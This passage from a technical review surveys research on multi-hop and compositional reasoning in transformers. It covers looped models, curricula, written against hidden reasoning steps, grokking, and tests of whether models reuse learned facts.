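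The researchers then trained looped models with a block of four layers on chains of up to 40 hops. The models had high accuracy even at 80 hops. To see what the models were using, the researchers took a 60-hop question and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from another 60-hop question. The correct answer's score changed most when the replaced activations were near the end of the list of relations. A model that had followed the chain should also have depended on the start and the early relations.

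The graph made this possible. If a relation leads from several nodes to the same one, each hop can reduce the number of nodes the walk might be on. After enough hops, the last few relations are a reliable statistical cue to the answer, wherever the walk began.

To remove the cue, Kohli and colleagues made every relation a permutation of the 200 nodes, so that two different nodes never lead to the same one. The last relations alone then reveal nothing about the answer. Training moved on to the next chain depth only when accuracy reached 95%. On the corrected data, the models reached these depths:

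| Loops in training | Deepest chain learned in training | Deepest chain with extra loops at test time | The same, after training only to 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |

With the usual number of loops, no model could solve chains deeper than those it had trained on. Extra loops helped only models that had trained with more than four loops. Standard transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned shallower chains than looped models with the same total depth, and failed on chains deeper than those in their training data.

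The 16-hop chain from the start of this section therefore took eight loops of four layers, or two layers per hop. This is slower than one hop per layer, but the block has only four layers' worth of weights. As loops were added, the right answer's margin over its closest rival rose to a peak and then declined, and the peak was lower for deeper chains. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline. The results also depended on how the initial weights were set. With a more common method, five runs of a five-loop model differed widely, and one showed no benefit from extra loops.

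These experiments weaken the case for a general law of exponential data growth. The looped models had only 15,000 questions for each chain depth, which is less than 1% of the two million possible four-hop questions and a far smaller share at 16 hops. Most of the difficulty came early. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few additional steps to reach 19 hops. The exponential growth that Yao and colleagues measured may apply mainly to standard transformers that have to learn a deep chain without practising on shorter ones.

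### Where a longer curriculum stalls

Curricula can also extend hidden search when the graph is in the prompt. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to output the next step of a proof directly. Each problem is a graph in which a correct path and one or more false ones leave the same node. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell which path is right.

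The curriculum raised the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount whenever the model reached 98% accuracy on recent training problems, and it kept easier problems in the training data. With increases of eight, the pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of 1 to 256. Training on the full range from the start gave about 45% accuracy with the same amount of computation. Both methods worked up to a lookahead of 128, but the curriculum needed less computation.

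The 98% accuracy is an average over all lookaheads, so the model could still have failed on the hardest problems. But it could have been guessing between two paths for at most about the ten largest lookaheads. Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so it can't follow 256 edges at one edge per layer. It must therefore have joined segments in parallel or found a statistical cue, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

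The size of the increases mattered. Training stalled at 128 when each stage added 64, and at 192 when each stage added 32. With increases of one, training didn't stall but was slow. It reached only 145 with the same amount of computation that took it to 256 with increases of eight or 16. An increase as large as the final target would amount to having no curriculum.

Progress also slowed as training continued. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the Pythia family, the last five of 75 stages took about 42% of all the computation. The researchers fitted a curve that levels off and estimated where each model would stop:

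| Model | Estimated maximum lookahead |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 51 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 82 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 235 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, pretrained | 324 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, from scratch | 120 |

The estimated limit of 82 is fairly reliable because the model had already reached 75, and a curve fitted to the first 70% of its stages predicted the rest well. The same test gave much larger errors for the pretrained Qwen model, so its estimate of 324 is rougher. Both limits apply to this curriculum, and a better one might change them.

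Larger Pythia models reached longer lookaheads, whereas Saparov and colleagues had found that scale didn't help when training had no curriculum. Pretraining helped even more than scale. With the same computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lookahead of 63 from pretrained weights and 23 from random ones. The highest figures in this study therefore don't apply to small transformers trained from scratch.

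### When extra layers replace written steps

Even when a transformer has far more layers than a problem has steps, answering directly may match writing out the steps only at depths seen in training. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". Depth here means the number of rounds of inference needed, and the training problems had at most six. Rules with several premises make these problems harder than simple chains, because the model must establish every premise before it can use the rule.

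At eight layers, direct answers were less accurate than written derivations. Using 128 layers closed the gap on problems of up to six rounds, including problems from graphs with a different structure. Written derivations remained more accurate on problems of seven to 12 rounds. With more layers, it also became easier to identify from the activations, using probes, which intermediate statements the model could prove. This is consistent with the model computing steps it doesn't write out, but the evidence comes only from probes.

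Training on written derivations also contributed to the improvement, along with the extra layers. Each model learned to give both a direct answer and a written derivation for the same problem, without access to one while producing the other. In eight-layer models, this raised direct accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points on problems within the training depth. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, to make statistical cues less useful, raised accuracy by seven points in models that were also trained on written derivations, but had no clear effect in those that weren't. A model without cues may also need help to learn the steps, as Abbe and colleagues found with cycles.

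### How far written steps generalize

A model that writes out its steps doesn't need more layers as the chain grows, but it still has to find the right fact for each step in a longer prompt. Huang, Wen and colleagues proved conditions under which a one-layer transformer can learn to do this. Their prompts define each variable by applying an action to the previous one, and the model writes the value of each variable in turn. At each step, attention has to find the current value and the next action, and the feed-forward network then applies the action.

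How long a chain the model can handle depends on the kind of action. Some actions work like moving the hand of a clock, where only one action leads from a given value to another. With these, a model trained on chains of one and two steps is almost perfectly accurate on chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of its vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. When the actions are all the permutations of a set of values, the model can handle chains only up to a constant factor longer than those it was trained on.

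The difference comes from attention. With permutations, many actions can turn the current value into the same next value (24 of the 120 when there are five values). Other actions in the prompt can therefore act as distractors, and the model learns to attend less sharply to the right one. Longer prompts contain more irrelevant text, so a little misplaced attention that did no harm on short chains eventually causes errors.

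A model can learn to solve longer chains by training on its own output. In each round, it writes chains of a length it can already handle, trains on them, and can then solve chains twice as long, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the maximum length. Experiments with a six-position clock and permutations of five values matched both predictions. The permutation task is the cup-shuffling problem, so this is also a proof that training can find a written solution to a problem that no fixed number of layers is believed to solve in one pass.

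The proof applies to an easier learning problem than usual. The researchers fix most of the attention weights at zero and, in the clock-like case, train the feed-forward network and attention in separate stages. They also evaluate each step with the correct earlier steps supplied. Khona and colleagues trained models to join subgraphs without these simplifications, and the models failed on chains with more subgraphs than any in their training data.

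### Writing out a search

If the graph branches, the model also has to choose which edge to follow. A written chain can include this search and its wrong turns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) analyse depth-first search, which follows one branch to a dead end, then steps back and tries another. They show that two layers are enough to write out such a search for any directed graph. With two layers, the product of the model's width, number of heads and numerical precision has to grow only slightly faster than the number of nodes, whereas with one layer it would have to grow with the square of that number.

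In their construction, the first layer records which node comes before each token. In the second layer, one attention head adds weight to unvisited neighbours of the current node, and another adds a smaller weight to the node the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and steps back otherwise.

More layers let the model look ahead before it writes. With k layers, for k of at least three, it can check whether a neighbour leads to the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) hops of the current node. This is two hops with three layers, five with five and 17 with seven. For a goal 16 hops away, a seven-layer model could avoid the dead ends that a two-layer model would write out. Here, doing more steps internally reduces the need to write steps out, and vice versa.

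Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find the two-layer version when the first layer and part of the second are fixed by hand. In their experiments, a model trained on relabelled copies of a single 16-node graph chose valid moves throughout 300 random graphs. Whether training would find the look-ahead version is an open question, and the failures at the first fork that Bachmann and Nagarajan report are a reason for doubt.

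### Depth against breadth

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found cases where written steps become less useful as problems get deeper, contrary to what the results above might suggest. They built a dataset of over 23 million logical statements with proofs and fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether each statement was true. Some models wrote a proof first, while others answered directly. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer ones.

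A task's depth is the number of different states a proof passes through, including wrong turns, and its breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad and mostly shallow sets of statements, while models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets. The difference was largest on the deepest set, which concerns fitting pigeons into holes, where it reached 50 percentage points for a model with seven billion parameters.

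The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes overall, but on deep problems they often kept writing and never gave an answer. The calculation for the 16-hop chain leaves out this failure because it assumes that the model always finishes and makes errors at a constant rate.

The deepest set is also narrow, so the comparison can't fully separate depth from breadth. To judge a statement in the other narrow set, a model only has to check whether one proposition occurs in a list. It can do this with a single lookup, however many steps the formal proof takes, so the length of a written proof is a poor measure of how many steps a direct answer needs.

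Tong and colleagues varied depth and breadth separately in a simpler task. A one-layer transformer stores in its weights a graph of B separate chains of D nodes each, and has to decide whether one node leads to another. It trains on pairs of nodes that are close together and is tested on pairs that are further apart. The models that write out steps list all the other nodes on the second node's chain before they answer.

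| | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs as B grows | Falls in proportion to 1/B² | Stays the same |
| Number of chains learnable at width H | Proportional to H² | Proportional to H² |
| Chain length learnable at width H | Proportional to H | Proportional to √H |

To learn chains four times as long, a direct model needs to be four times as wide, while one that writes out the steps needs to be 16 times as wide. The researchers attribute this to the long list, where the one relevant node makes up a smaller share of what attention processes as the list grows.

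Long outputs do have this drawback, but it doesn't show that direct models are better at following deep chains. In this task, the wrong pairs always come from different chains, so a direct model only has to recognise whether two nodes belong to the same chain, which it can do without following any edges. With few chains, this statistical cue is easy to learn and works at any distance. As the number of chains grows, the model increasingly relies on patterns that hold only for the nearby pairs in its training data.

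### The answer by regime

The boundaries between the three regimes below depend on the network and its training. A four-hop chain is shallow for a 12-layer model but at the limit for a four-layer one.

| Regime | Direct answers | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow chains, with fewer hops than layers | Hidden steps in order are possible, but may need a great deal of data: two million questions for four hops in the larger dataset of Yao and colleagues, or 232,000 with a curriculum | Usually reliable, because errors have few steps over which to build up |
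| Chains at the edge of network depth | Accuracy drops unless the model loops or joins segments: with three layers, 38% at four hops. A curriculum can extend the range, up to a limit | The number of layers needed stays the same: two are enough to write a full search, as Ma and Sojoudi show |
| Chains beyond training | Standard models mostly fail. With extra loops, a model of Kohli and colleagues went from 16 hops to 24, but too many loops reduced accuracy | Can generalize far if the model reliably finds each next step. Otherwise errors build up or, as Tong and colleagues found, the model may never finish |

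## What the results imply for claims of compositional reasoning

Small transformers can write correct chains for questions that never appeared in their training data. It is tempting to conclude that they reason compositionally, meaning that they solve new problems by reusing separately learned steps in new combinations. Written out in full, the argument is:

- The model writes correct chains on new inputs.
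- Its answers depend on those chains.
- It learned each step once and reuses it in new combinations.
- Therefore, it reasons compositionally.

Claims of compositional reasoning need separate tests of whether a model depends on the chains it writes and whether it can reuse the steps it has learned. A model can write correct chains without depending on them, and a model that does depend on them can still fail to reuse some of those steps.

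### How new the questions are

There is strong evidence that models can produce correct chains. They can combine path segments from training into paths that never appeared whole in the training data, and some transformers learned nearly all the paths in a graph from a tiny fraction of them. Even models that begin to produce false edges late in training still get most paths right.

But a question can be new in different ways. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and is asked when Barack's wife was born. Even if this question never appeared in training, both facts may have been used in other two-hop questions, or Michelle's birth year may have appeared only as a separate statement. Success in the first case shows that the model can recombine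 facts it was already trained to use in two-hop questions, but only success in the second suggests that it can combine any facts it has learned.

### Erasing the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* replaces the finished chain to test whether answers to group word problems depend on it. In the hardest of these problems, the input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and the model has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to applying them all in order. This is the cup-shuffling problem with half the possible rearrangements left out, which leaves 60 possible answers. The chain gives the combined rearrangement after each element of the input.

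Four-layer transformers trained on these chains had perfect accuracy on sequences of up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. After further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, models were 71–80% accurate on sequences of 32 elements with their chains and at chance without them.

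Theory predicts this result for long inputs. Without the chain, the model must find the answer in one pass, so no kind of training can raise its accuracy above the best that any fixed-depth circuit can reach. For rearrangements of five objects, that limit approaches chance as the input grows, provided that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NC¹.

A related theorem is about how the model produces the chain. Suppose a procedure of fixed depth tries to imitate the model's chains, and η is the average total variation distance between its chains and the model's. Then

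accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ η.

For a perfectly accurate model on this task, η is at least about 59/60, or 0.98. No procedure with a fixed number of rounds could write even roughly the same chains, so on long inputs later entries must depend on earlier ones.

### What erasing a chain can't prove

If a model drops to chance when its chain is erased, that shows the model needs the chain, but not that the task requires one. One of the easier word problems amounts to adding numbers on a clock with 60 positions. Models trained without chains solved it perfectly at 128 elements, because counting is enough. Models trained with chains still fell to chance on it when the researchers erased the chains.

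The same is true of short inputs in the hard problem. Without a chain, but with supervision at every position, models with two, four and eight layers could track the combined rearrangement over about the first 8, 30 and 110 elements. (These numbers are far larger than the numbers of layers, so the models must have combined several elements per layer.) A four-layer network can therefore handle eight elements in one pass, but the four-layer models trained with chains were at chance even on eight elements after erasure. The ceiling can't explain that drop, which probably happened because these models had never learned to answer without a chain.

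Erasing the whole chain also doesn't show that every step matters. The last entry in the chain is the answer, so a model that only copied that entry would drop to chance accuracy too. Results from a larger model show how much a stated answer can matter. When researchers kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of competition math problems, its accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%. That part of the reasoning already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases.

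A better test of a single step is to change one entry in the middle of the chain and see whether the later entries follow from the change. The models that solved equations usually continued from the substituted equation, and one automaton model almost always got the next state wrong when the previous state was replaced with a false one. Together with the erasure results, these findings are good evidence that some models depend on their chains step by step.

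The word problem also gives some support for reuse. There are more than 10^227 sequences of 128 elements but only 3,600 products of two elements, so a model that solves new sequences must be reusing the same products. However, the training chains presumably contained each product many times and at many positions. To test whether learning a step once is enough, researchers have to keep some steps out of the training chains.

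### When knowing both facts isn't enough

Wang, Yue and colleagues did this for hidden steps. They created 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 relations, which gave 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact separately and on two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. The model had to answer these questions without writing out the intermediate step.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted more than 99% of the training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had not exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on new questions built from the same 95% of facts became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

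The trained model first finds the middle node, Michelle, which is held at the position of the first relation by layer 5. The position of the second relation still holds that relation. The layers above combine the two to find 1964. Michelle was readable at layer 5 even before grokking began, but had very little influence on the answer then. The model was probably still recalling memorised answers to whole questions.

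Wang and colleagues suggest that the model switches methods because following two hops requires storing less than memorising every answer. Memorisation requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, while the two-hop circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, favours the solution that stores less. Grokking happened sooner with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data.

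None of this helped with the remaining 5% of facts. The model had learned each one, but its accuracy on questions that combined two of them was still zero after two million training steps. This is because the circuit needs a second-hop fact to have its own copy in the upper layers, and nothing in training leads the model to store that copy for a fact that is never used as a second hop.

However, the same kind of model could compare two entities, for example by age, using facts it had never used in a comparison during training. It could do this because it looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and needed only one copy of each. So whether a transformer can reuse a fact depends partly on where in the network the task requires it.

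### First hops and second hops

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used a similar setup but tested facts separately as first hops and as second hops. Their model eventually learned to use a held-out fact as the first hop but never as the second. They then took facts that the model used as first hops and removed them from the second hop of every training question. The model failed on exactly the new questions that needed those facts as second hops.

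First hops are easier because they come first in the token order. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so the vector at "Barack's wife" is the same whether the string ends there or continues with a request for a birth year. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first hop. Ye and colleagues call the success with held-out first hops illusory for this reason. That seems too harsh, since the model does use a fact in a combination that was not in its training data. But this reuse is fragile, since it appeared when 80% of the facts took part in two-hop questions and not when 50% or 30% did.

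The model also learned to answer new two-hop questions from two-hop questions alone, without separate training on single facts, although this took longer. In another test, the training data omitted some single facts but kept the two-hop questions that used them as first hops, and the model could still state the missing facts. Training on single facts, however, didn't reliably teach it to combine them.

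To check that the model used a middle node, the researchers copied its vector from one question into another. If the first question's middle node was Michelle and the second question asked for a birthplace, the model should output Michelle's birthplace. This worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation, and almost never before the model had begun to generalize. Yet even then, the researchers could read the middle node from the activations in 92% of cases where its fact belonged to the practised set.

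### Letting the second hop use the same layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that when a question asks for a single fact, the lower layers reach the answer by layer 5. A single linear map could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at that layer. Training on single facts therefore teaches the upper layers to pass on an answer rather than look one up.

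The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, with the entity and the relation supplied as internal vectors. This extra training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on questions that used those facts as second hops. Looping the layers, which had also helped in the experiments by Kohli and colleagues, removed most of the problem without this extra stage. On artificial data, the GPT-style models gave these results:

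| First fact practised in two-hop questions | Second fact practised as a second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves later | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Looping the layers fixed the failure less completely in other settings. A looped Llama-style model reached only 54% when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training. With natural-language questions, the looped GPT-style model reached 79% when only the second fact had not appeared in one, and 66% when neither had. Still, running the same layers twice mostly removed the failure, which had persisted through two million training steps in a standard model.

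Writing out the middle node should help for the same reason. Once the model outputs "Michelle", her name enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the model can look up her birth year as it learned to. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 8B Instruct couldn't combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. So the claim that a model learns a step once and can reuse it anywhere is much more plausible for written steps than for hidden ones in a standard transformer.

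### Who supplies the order of the steps

A model may be able to reuse each written step but still be unable to pick which step comes next. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested these abilities separately. In their graphs, each node has a number and each edge adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If A is 100, the edge from A to B adds 1, and the edge from B to C adds 2, then B is 101 and C is 103. The training strings contain only fragments of the full chain, such as A and B, mixed with unrelated nodes that have random numbers, but the test requires the complete chain.

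Some prompts contained worked examples with the same nodes in the same order but different numbers. Without an example, three-layer models almost never wrote the right sequence of nodes, although they computed the right number for a node when the prompt supplied the correct steps before it. One example sharply raised accuracy on complete chains, but further examples either didn't help or slightly lowered it. The final number was right about as often as the whole chain, which suggests that the models rarely got the right answer from an incomplete or faulty chain.

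Models did poorly when the training fragments were less than 0.3 times as long as the test chain, but their accuracy approached 100% at that ratio, for example with three-node fragments and ten-node chains. Accuracy also depended on the number of layers and attention heads. On five-node chains, a model with two layers and two heads per layer wrote every chain correctly. Accuracy was about 77% with one layer and two heads, or two layers and one head, and 2% with one of each.

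Yin and Wang found two mechanisms that explain these results. Induction heads copy the next node from the worked example, and other attention finds the number belonging to that node's parent (the node whose edge leads to it). When the researchers changed the parent's number, a probe could recover the new number from the model's activations in 74–82% of test cases, compared with below 5% for other nodes.

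The paper describes this as compositional reasoning, and the models do apply separately learned edges in a chain longer than any training fragment. But the worked example in the prompt already gives the complete order of the nodes, so the model only has to do the arithmetic, not work out how to combine the edges. The Bayes-net experiment by Prystawski and colleagues is better evidence that a model can choose connecting steps itself, although the model produced a complete set of them only about 70% of the time.

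### The case that transformers match fragments

The best-known argument against compositional reasoning in transformers comes from *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). They studied multiplication of long numbers, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem whose solution builds on the solutions to smaller problems. They represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results. GPT-4 and other models of the time became much less accurate as these graphs grew. Fine-tuned models did well on problems of the sizes seen in training but failed on larger ones, even when they wrote out their steps.

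The researchers also checked which parts of the solutions had appeared in the training data. When a model answered correctly, the relevant fragments of the computation had more often appeared there. They concluded that transformers match fragments of training computations and don't learn general procedures for solving the problems. They also argued that if each step has some chance of being wrong, long solutions will almost always fail.

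Matching fragments can still be compositional reasoning. A model that gets from A to C by recalling the edges A to B and B to C is matching fragments. It reasons compositionally if the fragments are single steps and it can join them in any valid order. The objection is strongest when a model needs long fragments or can join them only in familiar ways. The second-hop failure is an example, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their circuit explains the behaviour Dziri and colleagues observed.

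A defender can also say that the failures came from the training, not the architecture. In the two-hop experiment, accuracy was at most 9.2% when the model had fitted its training data, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that transformers can't combine facts. GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model than GPT-4, could multiply nine-digit numbers directly after training that removed the written steps in stages. But neither result fully answers the objection, because longer training didn't help with facts the two-hop model had never combined, and the multiplication model was accurate on numbers of the length it had trained on.

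The prediction that long solutions will almost always fail has held up worst. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The argument from error rates doesn't account for systems that can check their work and try again, which don't need to get every step right the first time.

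These proofs strongly support the first premise, because the problem was open and the training data could not have included a known proof. They also rule out the idea that AI systems can only reproduce whole solutions they have seen. They are much weaker evidence about reuse inside the network, because no one knows which fragments of the arguments were in the training data, and a correct proof doesn't show how the model chose each step.

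### Two-hop questions in small language models

Evidence from pretrained language models shows which findings from small transformers may carry over. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 two-hop questions about well-known facts and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models scored at least 19 out of 20 when asked about the facts separately, but answered only 11 to 14 of the two-hop questions correctly. For two of the three models, the two-hop score also changed with the phrasing.

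A typical error was to stop at the middle node, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This resembles the failure on second hops in small transformers, but the cause may be different, since no one controlled how often these facts appeared as second hops in the training data.

Some correct answers may also make the models seem better at combining facts than they are. One question goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris, but the tower is in Paris, so a model could answer by associating the two directly. As in the graph experiments, statistical cues have to be ruled out before a correct answer counts as evidence of two-hop reasoning.

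Yavuz then looked for neurons connected with the middle node. For each question that a model answered correctly, Yavuz copied in the activations that 12 selected neurons had on the question about the first fact alone. The model's answer then began with the middle node in 26 of 32 cases. Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. This shows that the selected neurons can push the model towards the middle node, but not that the model normally gets the node from them for the second hop. Activations from an unrelated question also disturbed the answer, and in many cases two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each shift it. Ye and colleagues used a stronger test, in which a different middle node should lead to a different final answer.

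### How larger models use their layers

In small transformers, hidden steps often appear one after another in successive layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). The models read short family stories with 2 to 10 hops, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and had to name the relationship between the first and last person.

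The evidence was limited and does not show that the models resolve one hop per layer. In some of the larger models, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones, but most smaller models showed little difference. The models generally began passing information between tokens earlier when the chain was longer.

Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories made the layer-by-layer pattern clearer. Answers to harder questions appeared in later layers, and the models used more of their layers to combine information. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 hops. Models fine-tuned with only small adjustments to attention kept their language ability and remained accurate on the longer stories, but showed much less of the pattern.

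Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model can't use all its layers for one task, because some of them do other work, such as turning tokens into meaningful units. A transformer trained only on graphs has no such constraint. Its hidden steps may therefore form a neat sequence partly because it has nothing else to learn.

The success on longer stories also calls for caution. All the family trees had three generations, so longer stories contained more siblings, and adding a brother or sister to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. A 15-hop story may therefore take far fewer than 15 steps to solve.

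### Practising parts or whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger model can learn skills separately and then combine them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter language model, on operations such as inserting an item into a list. One version practised single operations, and the other practised sequences in which each operation started from the result of the last. Both earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The researchers trained both on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30.

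Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was larger when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting, and it also appeared in two other language models, with seven and eight billion parameters. It was largest in a task where the model had to work on several branches and then merge the results. Every version was almost perfect on the separate operations in that task, but the one trained only on those operations quickly fell to nearly zero on the full task.

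This resembles the result from Ye et al., whose small transformers learned single facts from two-hop questions more easily than the reverse. The cause is probably different, because these language models could write out their steps. He et al. point to errors that build up over a sequence, and to kinds of intermediate results that training on single operations may never include. The comparison also favoured training on sequences. Both versions had the same number of training steps, but a sequence contains many operations, so the version trained on sequences may have had more practice with each operation.

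Even the version trained on sequences became much less accurate as the branching problems grew. Therefore, if a small transformer or a language model does every part perfectly, that is weak evidence that it can do the whole task.

### Why small failures and successes don't settle the matter

A failed experiment with a small transformer shows that one combination of architecture, data and training didn't produce a general method, and changing any of these can change the result. Looping fixed most of the second-hop failure, and a large training corpus may partly have the same effect by chance, since it often mentions a common fact in many different contexts. A language model can also write out the middle node. The failure is therefore a reason to test large models on rare facts without written steps, but it doesn't show a general limit on what they can do.

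The proofs about fixed depth cover every model of that depth, whatever its size or training. But they limit only what a model can compute in a single pass, and only on inputs that can grow without bound.

Success in a small transformer doesn't guarantee success in a large model either. The four-layer transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* were perfect on 128 rearrangements because they had trained on nothing else. Qwen3-32B, a general 32-billion-parameter language model from 2025, had to do the same task from a written description. With its full written reasoning, it got 62% of the sequences of four right and 29% of the sequences of eight. It had to find each result in a long prompt and decide how to organise its work, while the small models' training had already covered both.

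Wang, Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2024. On a comparison task with thousands of facts to search through, their small transformer was 99.3% accurate. The best large model they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 37.3%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The small model had learned the facts over very long training, while the large ones had to find them in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of model reasons better. Most of the large models' written chains that ended in a correct answer contained invented facts or logical errors, so a correct answer after a plausible chain was not enough to establish even the first premise.

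The explanation from the work on second hops in small transformers can also be tested on standard language models. It predicts that a model will combine a newly learned fact with others more easily if its training also uses that fact as a second hop. Researchers could fine-tune a large open model on invented facts, with half appearing only as separate statements and half also appearing as the second hop in other questions, while keeping the total number of mentions the same. If the model then combined facts from each half equally well without writing any steps, the explanation would not hold for that model.
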